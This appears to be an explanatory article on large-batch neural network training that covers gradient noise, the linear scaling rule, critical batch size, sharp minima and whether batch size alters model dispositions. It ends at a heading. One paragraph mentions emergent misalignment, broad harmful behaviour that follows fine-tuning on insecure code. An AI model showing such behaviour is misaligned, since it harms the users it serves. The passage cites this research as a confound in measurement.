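# Does Very Large Batch Training Change What Neural Networks Learn and the Values They Acquire?

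## What batch size changes in training, and what would count as a change in values

Batch size is the number of training examples averaged into each update of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers raise it mainly for speed, because many processors can work on one large batch at once. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, raised the batch size for training an image classifier from 256 images to 8,192. This cut training time from 29 hours on 8 processors to one hour on 256 processors, with the same accuracy.

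Larger batches also make each update less random. Researchers have long thought that this randomness helps networks find solutions that generalize, meaning that they keep working on new data. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) cites a version of the idea from 1993. If the idea is right, batch size could affect not only training speed but also which cues a classifier relies on, or how a language model acts on requests unlike those in its training. Most of the measurements are of loss and accuracy, though, so any conclusion about values has to be inferred from them.

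### Loss, gradient and noise

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. With w standing for all the weights together, the average loss over N training examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, w).$$

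The gradient of L is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its slope lowers the loss. The exact gradient needs a pass over all N examples for a single move, so practitioners estimate it from a random batch of B examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell(x, w_t).$$

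The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights. One update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs (repeated-data training), while most language models see each piece of text about once (single-pass training). For language models, the batch size B can be counted in sequences or tokens, so its unit matters. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a batch of 32 sequences for the language model Pythia contains about 65,000 tokens, and the 1,024-sequence batch from Pythia's original training contains about two million.

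The gradient computed on a random batch equals the gradient over the full data on average, but the gradient of any single batch differs from it. This difference is called gradient noise. It shrinks as the batch grows, just as the error of an opinion poll shrinks with more respondents, because the average of B independent draws has the variance of one draw divided by B. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, write the covariance of the noise as C/B, where B is the batch size and C describes how much the gradients of single examples differ from one another. For a batch drawn without repeats from a dataset of N examples, the exact factor is 1/B − 1/N instead of 1/B, so the noise is zero when the batch contains the whole dataset.

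With a million training examples, an epoch has 10,000 steps at B = 100 and 100 steps at B = 10,000. The variance of the gradient noise is 100 times smaller with the larger batch, so its standard deviation, the typical error in the gradient estimate, is one tenth as large. Both runs compute a million per-example gradients per epoch, but the large-batch run combines them into fewer, more precise steps.

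### Why the ratio η/B matters

The noise reaches the weights only after multiplication by η, so batch size alone does not fix how much randomness training contains. A rough calculation gives the right quantity. Suppose that over some stretch of training the gradient stays near a constant g, that the gradient of a single example scatters around it with standard deviation σ, and that each batch is an independent draw. After N/B steps the steady part of the movement is (N/B)·η·g. The random parts add up like a random walk, with variance (N/B)·η²·σ²/B. Rearranging gives

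$$\text{steady movement} = N\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,g, \qquad \text{variance of random movement} = N\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right)^{2}\sigma^{2}.$$

Learning rate and batch size enter only through their ratio. In the example with a million training examples:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Steps | Steady movement | Random movement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 g | 1 σ |
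| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 g | 0.01 σ |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 g | 1 σ |

Raising the batch size B without changing the learning rate η reduces noise, but the weights also move much less far than they did with the small batch. Multiplying both B and η by the same factor k, which is the linear scaling rule of Goyal and colleagues, restores the distance and the noise.

Their argument for the rule compares k small steps with one large step on the same examples. Each small step uses a gradient computed at a slightly new position, whereas the large step uses gradients all computed at the starting position. If the gradient barely changes over the k small steps, one step with learning rate kη ends in nearly the same place as k steps with learning rate η. Jastrzębski and colleagues reach the same ratio, η/B, by treating SGD as a continuous random process, and Smith and colleagues call this ratio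 the "temperature" of training. When Jastrzębski's group trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the learning curves for η = 0.001 with batches of 128 images and η = 0.005 with batches of 640 nearly coincided.

The linear scaling rule fails under predictable conditions. Early in training the weights change too fast for the constant-gradient assumption to hold, so Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. In their experiments accuracy also fell rapidly beyond a batch of about 8,000 images, probably because the rule calls for very large learning rates, such as the 10 in the table. On a bowl-shaped loss, steps overshoot and training diverges once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so η cannot keep rising with B. In Smith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the best learning rate rose in proportion to batch size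 at first and then stayed flat. Once η stops rising, larger batches do reduce the noise. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains why linear scaling also fails at very small batches. For Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) reports that scaling η with the square root of B tracks small-batch training better.

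If researchers raise B and η together, within the range where the rule works, they hold the noise roughly constant, so finding no difference between the resulting models is weak evidence about the effects of noise.

### How noise could select a solution

Regularization usually means a term that developers add to the loss, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Implicit regularization is the training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, even though no term in the loss favors them. It can occur only when the loss has several solutions, as a deep network's loss does.

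The usual explanation of how noise would affect which minimum training reaches relies on sharpness, the rate at which the loss rises when the weights move slightly. A flat minimum has low sharpness. Jastrzębski and colleagues measure sharpness by Tr(H), the sum of the curvatures of the loss at the minimum, and derive an expected loss of (η/4B)·Tr(H) for a network jittering around a minimum of zero loss. The derivation needs strong assumptions, including that the gradient covariance equals the curvature matrix H. The intuition doesn't depend on them, because the same jitter raises the loss more around a sharp minimum than around a flat one, so a noisy run tends to leave sharp minima. Researchers still dispute how much this has to do with generalization.

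*On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, by Li, Malladi and Arora, shows that removing gradient noise can greatly lower test accuracy. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the same learning rate in every run. Test accuracy was 89.4 percent with batches of 125 images and 75.5 percent with full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise. Adding Gaussian noise of matching covariance to the full-batch gradients brought it to 89.3 percent, so the benefit did not depend on the noise coming from sampled images. The difference is easy to overinterpret, because Li's group attributed the sudden drop in the full-batch run to an interplay between weight decay and the network's normalization layers, and a learning rate chosen separately for full-batch training might have narrowed the gap.

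### Same path or different function

There are two broad possibilities for what a larger batch does. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, call them the "golden path" and the "fork in the road". On the golden path, small-batch training follows the route that noiseless training would take, with some wobble, and batch size affects only cost, stability and speed. At a fork, the noise sends training into a different region, and the finished network computes a different function from inputs to outputs. (They argue for the golden path in single-pass training and for the fork in repeated-data training.)

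For a bowl-shaped loss with steady Gaussian noise and a fixed learning-rate schedule, Vyas's group prove that the average position of the weights at every step is the same as it would be without noise, and that more noise only raises the expected loss. There is no such guarantee for deep networks. To tell whether two deep networks have learned different things, we have to compare their outputs rather than their weights, because networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have different weights but behave identically.

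The comparison also has to be fair, but two runs with different batch sizes cannot match on everything. Researchers can hold one of three things equal, depending on the question they want to answer.

**Equal examples.** Both runs process the same amount of data, which is the practical comparison when the dataset or computing budget is fixed. In the million-example case, the small batch gets 10,000 updates and the large one gets 100. The large-batch run therefore has both less noise and far fewer updates, and either could contribute to a difference in results. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a Romanian language model, acknowledges this problem. It tested batches of 4 to 256 examples on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found the lowest loss at 64, but it did not retune the learning rate for each size, and it describes the run at 256 as "comparatively update-starved". *Pre-training under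 infinite compute* (2025) also finds that smaller batches work best for a fixed number of data points.

An **equal-steps** comparison gives both runs the same number of updates, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the noise in each update. But the large-batch run processes more data. Over 10,000 steps, a run with B = 10,000 processes 100 million examples, which is 100 passes over a dataset that a run with B = 100 goes through once. In single-pass training the extra examples are all new, so an advantage for the large batch may partly come from the additional data.

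Comparing runs at equal loss means stopping each one when it reaches the same loss, then checking whether equally competent networks do different things. Vyas and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' output probabilities, averaged over test inputs. They compare it with the distance between two runs that have the same batch size but different random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other chance elements of training. A small-batch network still carries random noise from its latest steps, so they raise its batch size partway through training to reduce this noise before drawing conclusions.

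Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from differences in how studies compare batch sizes and choose learning rates. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models, retuning the learning rate and related settings at every batch size, and found no evidence that larger batches necessarily harm performance on new data. They also found that larger batches reduce the number of training steps proportionally only up to a point, called the critical batch size, after which the savings diminish.

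For dispositions, the number of steps may be the most serious confound. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before the broad misbehaviour develops, so stopping early can avoid it. Suppose two copies of a model are fine-tuned on the same examples, but one uses a batch 16 times larger and so takes one sixteenth as many steps. If that copy behaves better, the reason may be that its training ended before the misbehaviour developed, rather than any other effect of the larger batch.

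### From accuracy to dispositions

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to what a network has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label. Position was a shortcut feature, an easy cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails later, while shape was the core feature, which continues to predict the label. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) distinguishes attributes that are always part of the object, as limbs are part of a dog, from those that merely tend to appear beside it.

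A model's out-of-distribution behaviour is what it does on inputs drawn differently from its training data, and only there does a model that relies on the shortcut behave differently from one that relies on the core feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) focuses on training sets in which the core feature predicts every label and the shortcut predicts most of them. This is also the informative case for batch size, because nothing in the data forces the network to use the shortcut, so any reliance on it must come from the network's design or how it was trained.

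Networks with nearly identical test scores can differ widely on such inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They then tested the models on cases such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not, and accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. Chance differences between runs, not batch size, caused this spread. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in medical imaging and other fields, and warn that choices made for convenience, such as a step-size schedule, can determine how a model behaves in use. Batch size is also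 such a choice, though applying their warning to it is an inference.

A value can be measured indirectly as a disposition, a tendency in a model's behaviour that holds across situations. One piece of rash advice is not enough to establish a rash disposition, and neither is a model's description of itself. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality questionnaires to 56 language models. The questionnaires pair items such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". A real trait makes the two ratings differ, whereas a habit of choosing high numbers makes them similar. Habits of that kind explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. If two models that differed only in batch size got different questionnaire scores,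 the first explanation to check would be a difference in how they use the rating scale.

Models' behavior is better evidence of their dispositions than their self-reports. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into about 2,300 realistic requests for advice and put them to 25 models. Models that rated themselves low on impulsiveness often recommended the impulsive course. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), more capable models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general but no better at identifying their own tendencies. Prompts also strongly affect measured values. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five assigned personas and attributed 79 percent of the variance in value scores to the persona and 21 percent to the model. To count as a change in disposition, a batch-size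 effect would have to persist across prompts, as the differences between models did across personas.

A change in values would also have to exceed the variation between seeds, which is considerable for language models. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), fine-tuning for answer style raised the share of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. The spread between seeds is larger than the smallest effect. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) report in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that models differing only in seed converge, diverge and then slowly converge again during training, and that smaller models never complete the last phase. One measurement of seed variation therefore can't be applied to every model size and stage of training.

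Good evidence about values would thus come from comparing how models trained at different batch sizes behave in unfamiliar situations. The models would have the same architecture and data, with several seeds and a tuned learning rate at each batch size, and would be compared at equal loss and, where possible, equal steps. Existing work tends to meet only some of these conditions. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compares batch-size schedules for a one-billion-parameter language model and tests it on text outside the training data, but it measures loss on that text, not behavior.

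*Latent Taxonomies* comes closer in design. It tests how a language model extends a newly learned property from one member of a category to others, using batches of 32 and 1,024 sequences with the same seeds and test questions. At both batch sizes, the models did best on what they had memorized, next best within a category and worst across categories. However, the effect sizes are not comparable, because batches of both sizes contained the same number of sequences about the new property. Those sequences therefore had one thirty-second of the weight in the larger batch's average.

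## Measuring the critical batch size

The critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few additional training steps, varies hugely from task to task. By 2018 developers were training image classifiers with batches of thousands of images, while OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 used batches of more than a million time steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, traced the difference to how much gradients vary between individual examples. They summarized this variation in a ratio, the gradient noise scale, which gives a rough estimate of the critical batch size from a single training run.

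### The gradient noise scale

Let G be the exact gradient and Σ the covariance of the gradients of single examples, so that the noise in a batch of B examples has covariance Σ/B. Now take one step with learning rate η against the batch gradient. If the loss near the current weights is quadratic with curvature matrix H, the expected loss after the step is

$$L - \eta |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\left(G^{\top}HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

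The term with the minus sign is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is the cost of overshooting, and noise adds to that cost in proportion to 1/B. Choosing η to make the whole expression as small as possible gives the best improvement that one step can be expected to achieve:

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top}HG}.$$

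Here ΔL_max is the improvement from a step without noise. If the noise scale B_noise is 1,000 examples, a batch of 100 achieves 9 percent of ΔL_max per step, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50 percent, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91 percent.

Computing H for a large network is expensive. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels and leaves a simpler ratio:

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

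The numerator is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the weights, and the denominator is the squared length of the exact gradient. At this batch size, the expected squared error of the batch's gradient equals the squared length of the exact gradient. Much smaller batches give gradients that are mostly noise. Two much larger batches give almost the same gradient, so most of the computation on the second is redundant.

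Measuring this ratio takes almost no extra computation when many processors share a batch. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Each processor has the gradient of its own small share before the averaging, and all of them have the gradient of the full batch afterwards. Applying the formula to the squared lengths at these two batch sizes gives two equations, which can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ).

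### Steps against examples

A batch that achieves only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the noiseless improvement needs 1 + B_noise/B steps to do the work of one noiseless step. Each of those steps processes B examples, which makes B + B_noise examples altogether. Let S_min be the number of steps that noiseless training would take to reach some chosen loss, and B_crit the average noise scale along the way. The steps S and examples E that a real run needs to reach the same loss are then

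$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = S_{\min}\left(B + B_{\text{crit}}\right).$$

Very small batches bring E down towards its minimum, E_min = S_min·B_crit. Dividing each equation by its minimum, subtracting 1 and multiplying the results gives the trade-off in the form that McCandlish and colleagues published:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1, \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}.$$

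| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 × critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × critical | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Using ten times that batch size cuts the steps from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum but raises the examples from 2 to 11 times the minimum.

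To test the formula, McCandlish's group trained image classifiers, image generators, a small language model and game-playing agents at many batch sizes, choosing the learning rate separately for each. Most of the results fitted the curve well, but the noise scale predicted the critical size only roughly. For ImageNet, the average critical size was 15,000 images and the average noise scale was 30,000. For the language model, the critical size was 100,000 tokens and the noise scale was 150,000. For a one-against-one version of Dota, however, the critical size was 3 million frames and the noise scale was only 300,000.

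The critical size also rose steeply during training, starting at 1,000 images in the ImageNet run and 700 tokens in the language-model run. McCandlish's group expected this, because the exact gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the gradients of individual examples vary about as much as before. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) adds that in language models this variation grows as the weights move away from their starting point.

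The learning rate also affects the measurement. When the group temporarily lowered the ratio η/B by a factor of 16, the measured noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then fell back once they restored the old settings. They attribute this to noisier runs sitting higher up the walls of the loss surface, where the gradient is larger relative to its variance. A noise scale measured with too low a learning rate is therefore misleadingly high.

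### Branched training runs

The derivation considers one step at a time and assumes a quadratic loss and a well-chosen learning rate. *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, by William Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, objects mainly to two further assumptions. The first is that training uses plain SGD, but language model developers mostly use Adam and related optimizers. The second, which the simple ratio requires, is that curvature is equal in all directions. This is not true of real networks.

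Merrill's group measured the critical size directly instead, on two versions of the institute's open language model OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They followed these steps:

1. Take a saved copy of the model from some point in its training, where it used batch size B and learning rate η.
2. Start several branches from that copy, each with batch size kB for a different k. Under Adam, set the learning rate to √k·η.
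3. Train every branch on 2 billion more tokens, so that the loss can recover from the jolt of the change.
4. Increase k until the smoothed loss ends up more than 0.01 above that of a smaller batch. The last batch size before that point is the critical size at this stage of training.

The method assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will stay level afterwards. It also depends on the tolerance of 0.01, which the group chose arbitrarily.

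In both models the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 16.8 million tokens. The two curves were similar, which suggests that developers could measure the critical size on a small model before training a large one. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7-billion-weight model it did not follow the same trend over time. It had worked better in 2018, on much smaller models.

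If the critical size starts low and grows, a run can begin with small batches and enlarge them later, a practice known as batch size warmup. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller OLMo model on 608 billion tokens this way, starting at 1,024 documents per batch and doubling after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. They compared it with runs that kept the batch at 1,024 or 4,096 documents throughout. All three runs then had a further 50 billion tokens of training while the learning rate fell to zero. Their final results were:

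| Schedule | Steps saved | Training loss | Loss on correct answers to test questions (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,024 documents | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warmup from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| Fixed at 4,096 documents | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The warmup run took 43 percent fewer steps with no increase in training loss. The differences in training loss are all smaller than 0.01, which the group treated as noise, so even the run with a fixed large batch did very little worse. The last column is more relevant to what the models learned. It measures how low a probability each model gave to the right answers on science, common sense, mathematics and programming questions, and the small fixed batch did best. The contrast was sharper before the final stage, when the small-batch run was worst on training loss and best on the questions. That could reflect a real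 difference between the models, but with one run per schedule there is no way to distinguish it from variation between seeds.

### How the critical size grows with data

Branched runs give the critical batch size at one moment of training, but a developer who wants a single batch size for a whole run needs a different estimate. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) fitted one in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text, using Adam and batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences, each 512 tokens long. For each model, they set the target loss to what a run with 256 sequences per batch reached after about 20 tokens per weight. They then counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach that loss. Their critical size B* is the largest batch that needs at most 20 percent more steps, and therefore at most 20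 percent more tokens, than it would under perfect scaling.

By this definition, B* is much smaller than the critical size defined by McCandlish's group, which allows the number of examples to double. Both groups fitted the same form of curve, with steps equal to a constant plus another constant divided by B, so the two definitions can be compared on one set of data. For the largest model in the study, the fitted constants give a critical size of about 2,500 sequences (1.3 million tokens) under the 20 percent rule and about 11,100 sequences (5.7 million tokens) under the older one. The ratio of the older size to the newer one approaches five for large batches.

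When Zhang's group held the amount of data fixed and enlarged the model, B* hardly moved. It rose with the amount of data D:

$$B^{*} = 22.91 \cdot D^{0.47}.$$

Ten times as much data therefore allows a batch about three times as large. The group's table of forecasts labels D in billions of tokens, but its entries match the formula only if D is in millions of tokens and B* is in sequences of 512 tokens. With those units, a run on 100 billion tokens has a critical batch size of 4,973 sequences, or about 2.5 million tokens. The rounded constants above give a figure 3 percent higher. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses tokens for both quantities, which gives 3.4 million tokens for the same run, and then keeps its batch size at least 20 percent below the formula's result for safety.

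The law is based on single-pass training runs of up to about 25 billion tokens and does not cover repeated data. Even within that range, it does not hold for every setup. For 10.4 billion tokens, it gives a batch size of about 0.9 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens on that amount of data, retuning the learning rate each time, and the best loss at 2 million was within 0.004 of the others. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), by contrast, the loss under AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, hit a "cliff" at 4 million tokens per batch. That paper tuned the learning rate only at 1 million tokens per batch and scaled it with the square root of the batch size, so a poor learning rate may explain some of the cliff.

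### When the learning rate does not adapt

The trade-off formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that this does not hold under a now common schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and falls at the end. They trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion weights with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all at a constant learning rate of 0.0006. At first the small batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the formula predicts, but later in training they needed more than the large ones.

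The reason is visible in the expression for the expected loss after one step. With η fixed, the cost of noise does not shrink when the gain from moving downhill does. If the curvature is scaled to 1 and η is small, a step improves the loss on average only when

$$B > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\, B_{\text{noise}}.$$

Because the noise scale grows during training, training with a batch size that was large enough early on eventually stops making progress. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the critical batch size with two quantities: the smallest batch size that can reach a given loss, and the batch size that reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls.

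The learning rate explains much of this result, which Zhou's group presents as a failure of the older theory under the new schedule. McCandlish's group also used constant learning rates, but picked the best one for each batch size, so their small-batch runs could take smaller steps and keep improving. Zhou's group used the same rate for every batch size. Developers often train this way, so the finding is useful in practice, but the small batches did worse partly because the learning rate was too high for them.

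Zhou's group then trained two larger models with a batch size that rose from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, changing every 125 billion tokens. This schedule gave lower training loss than a fixed batch of 4 million and better scores on general-knowledge exams in English and Chinese. It also takes about 12 percent more steps over 500 billion tokens, which may account for some of the gain. The advantage almost vanished with weaker weight decay.

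*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives a compatible result from a formula for the final loss. For a fixed amount of data, the best batch size schedule depends on the shape of the learning-rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, the batch size should start at half its average and pass the average three quarters of the way through training. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the batch size should stay constant. Li, Bu and Xu also tested whether only the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, matters by comparing pairs of runs with the same ratio throughout and the same number of tokens. Lowering η always gave a lower validation loss than raising B, by 0.017 to 0.743, so for language models the claim that only the ratio matters is at best an approximation.

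### Batch sizes of current models

Developers of large models mostly set their batch schedules by hand. According to *LIBRA* (2026), the batch size for Meta's LLaMA 3 rose from 4 to 8 to 16 million tokens, and MiniMax-01's doubled in stages from 16 to 128 million. DeepSeek-V3's batch size grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens of training.

Several reports from 2026 give both the batch size and the amount of data, which allows a comparison with Zhang's law. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models whose batches started small and grew to 75.5 million and 94.4 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a batch of 100.6 million tokens throughout training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a research run whose batch grew through seven sizes, from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens.

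| Model or run | Training tokens | Largest batch (tokens) | Zhang's law, extended (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-core run | 2.07 trillion | 25 million | 11 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 75.5 million | 40 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 94.4 million | 40 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 46 million |

All four batches are about twice the extrapolated estimate. For the DeepSeek models, that estimate extends the law more than 1,000 times beyond the data used to fit it, so a factor of two means little. Even if the estimate were exact, training at twice the critical size under the 20 percent rule would take only about 40 percent more tokens than training with a very small batch. That size is also well below the critical size as McCandlish's group defined it. The DeepSeek batches are four to six times the size at which the OLMo measurements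 leveled off, but those measurements came from much shorter training.

The architecture matters too. The DeepSeek-V4 models and the Olmo-core run are mixtures of experts, networks in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that if each token uses 8 of 256 experts and the load is even, each expert receives about 3 percent of the batch, or about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The shared parts of the network receive the full batch, but most of the weights are in the experts and have noisier gradients than the total batch size suggests. The DeepSeek-V4 models also use the Muon optimizer for most of their weights, whereas Zhang's law is based on training with Adam.

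Training with these batches can still take many steps. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 100.6 million tokens per batch and took about 447,000 steps, roughly three times as many as the small-batch OLMo run. Its fixed batch was probably far above the critical size at the beginning of training, when the critical size was near zero in the OLMo measurements. But the 500 billion tokens over which Merrill's group raised the batch would be only about 1 percent of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training data, and the DeepSeek model's learning rate was still rising over the first 2,000 steps, or 200 billion tokens.

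### Loss and function

All of these estimates count the steps or tokens needed to reach a given loss. McCandlish and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory, which in their words "says nothing about generalization". A run at ten times the critical batch size can reach the same loss as a small-batch run, and the formula predicts how many examples it will need. But the formula doesn't include the networks' outputs, so it can't show whether the two trained networks compute the same function.

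The same group made a preliminary check on small image datasets, where training repeats the data, by counting the steps needed to reach a given test loss instead of a given training loss. The two critical batch sizes agreed for most of training, but at the very end the one for test loss fell slightly below the one for training loss, consistently across the datasets. So large batches remained efficient at fitting the training images slightly longer than at improving on new ones.

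With a fixed amount of data, a run above the critical batch size also ends at a higher loss, because it learns less from each token. Researchers would have to train it on more data to compare it with a small-batch run at equal loss.

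## The 2016 sharp-minima experiment and the dispute it began

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found that networks trained with large batches did worse on new examples than networks trained with small batches, even when both fit the training data equally well. They proposed that large batches lead training to sharp minima, which generalize badly. Much of the later work on batch size tries to repair or replace this explanation.

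### The original experiment

Keskar's group trained six classifiers. Two were fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. One learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and the other speech sounds (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The group trained a shallow and a deep design on each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The small batch was 256 examples, and the large batch was a tenth of the training set, which came to 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset, 6,000 for MNIST and about 72,000 speech samples for TIMIT. The group trained every network with the Adam optimizer, from five random starting points, until the loss stopped improving.

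To measure sharpness, the group searched a small box around the finished weights for the point with the highest training loss. Each weight w_i could move by at most ε(|w_i| + 1), with ε = 0.001 in the main test. The measure is the rise in loss, scaled and multiplied by 100:

$$\phi = 100 \times \frac{\max_{\delta \in \text{box}} L(w+\delta) - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}.$$

If the loss at the minimum is close to zero, a sharpness of 205 means that the highest loss found inside the box was about 2. Random guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3, so a tiny change to the weights can raise such a network's loss almost to the level of guessing.

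| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
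| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large-batch training gave test accuracy 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower than small-batch training, although training accuracy was above 98 percent in every case. Its solutions were 9 to 220 times as sharp. The group stopped the search after ten iterations to save computation, so it was inexact, but large differences also appeared when they confined it to random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space. Around the sharp minima, the loss rose quickly along only about 5 percent of the dimensions and was fairly flat along the rest.

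Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to gradient noise. They argued that this noise pushes small-batch training out of narrow basins and into wide ones, while a large-batch run stays in the first basin it enters. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch, and continued training every copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima and were inaccurate, while later copies ended in flatter minima and were more accurate. The small-batch phase seemed to have already found a wide basin, which the large-batch phase only settled into. This fits the noise account, but the later copies had also received many more updates before the switch.

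One result in the paper's appendix counts against sharpness as the cause of the accuracy gap. The group retrained the four image networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted pictures. The deep CIFAR-10 network then reached 90.26 percent accuracy with large batches and 89.82 percent with small ones, and the deep CIFAR-100 network also did better with large batches. With large batches, the two shallow networks came within about 1.5 points of their small-batch accuracy. The large-batch solutions remained sharp, with a sharpness value of 469 for the deep CIFAR-10 network, so Keskar's group considered the remedy incomplete. The result can equally be read as a sign that a sharp network can generalize well, though the group gave no sharpness values for the small-batch networks trained on the altered pictures.

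### Too few updates or too little noise

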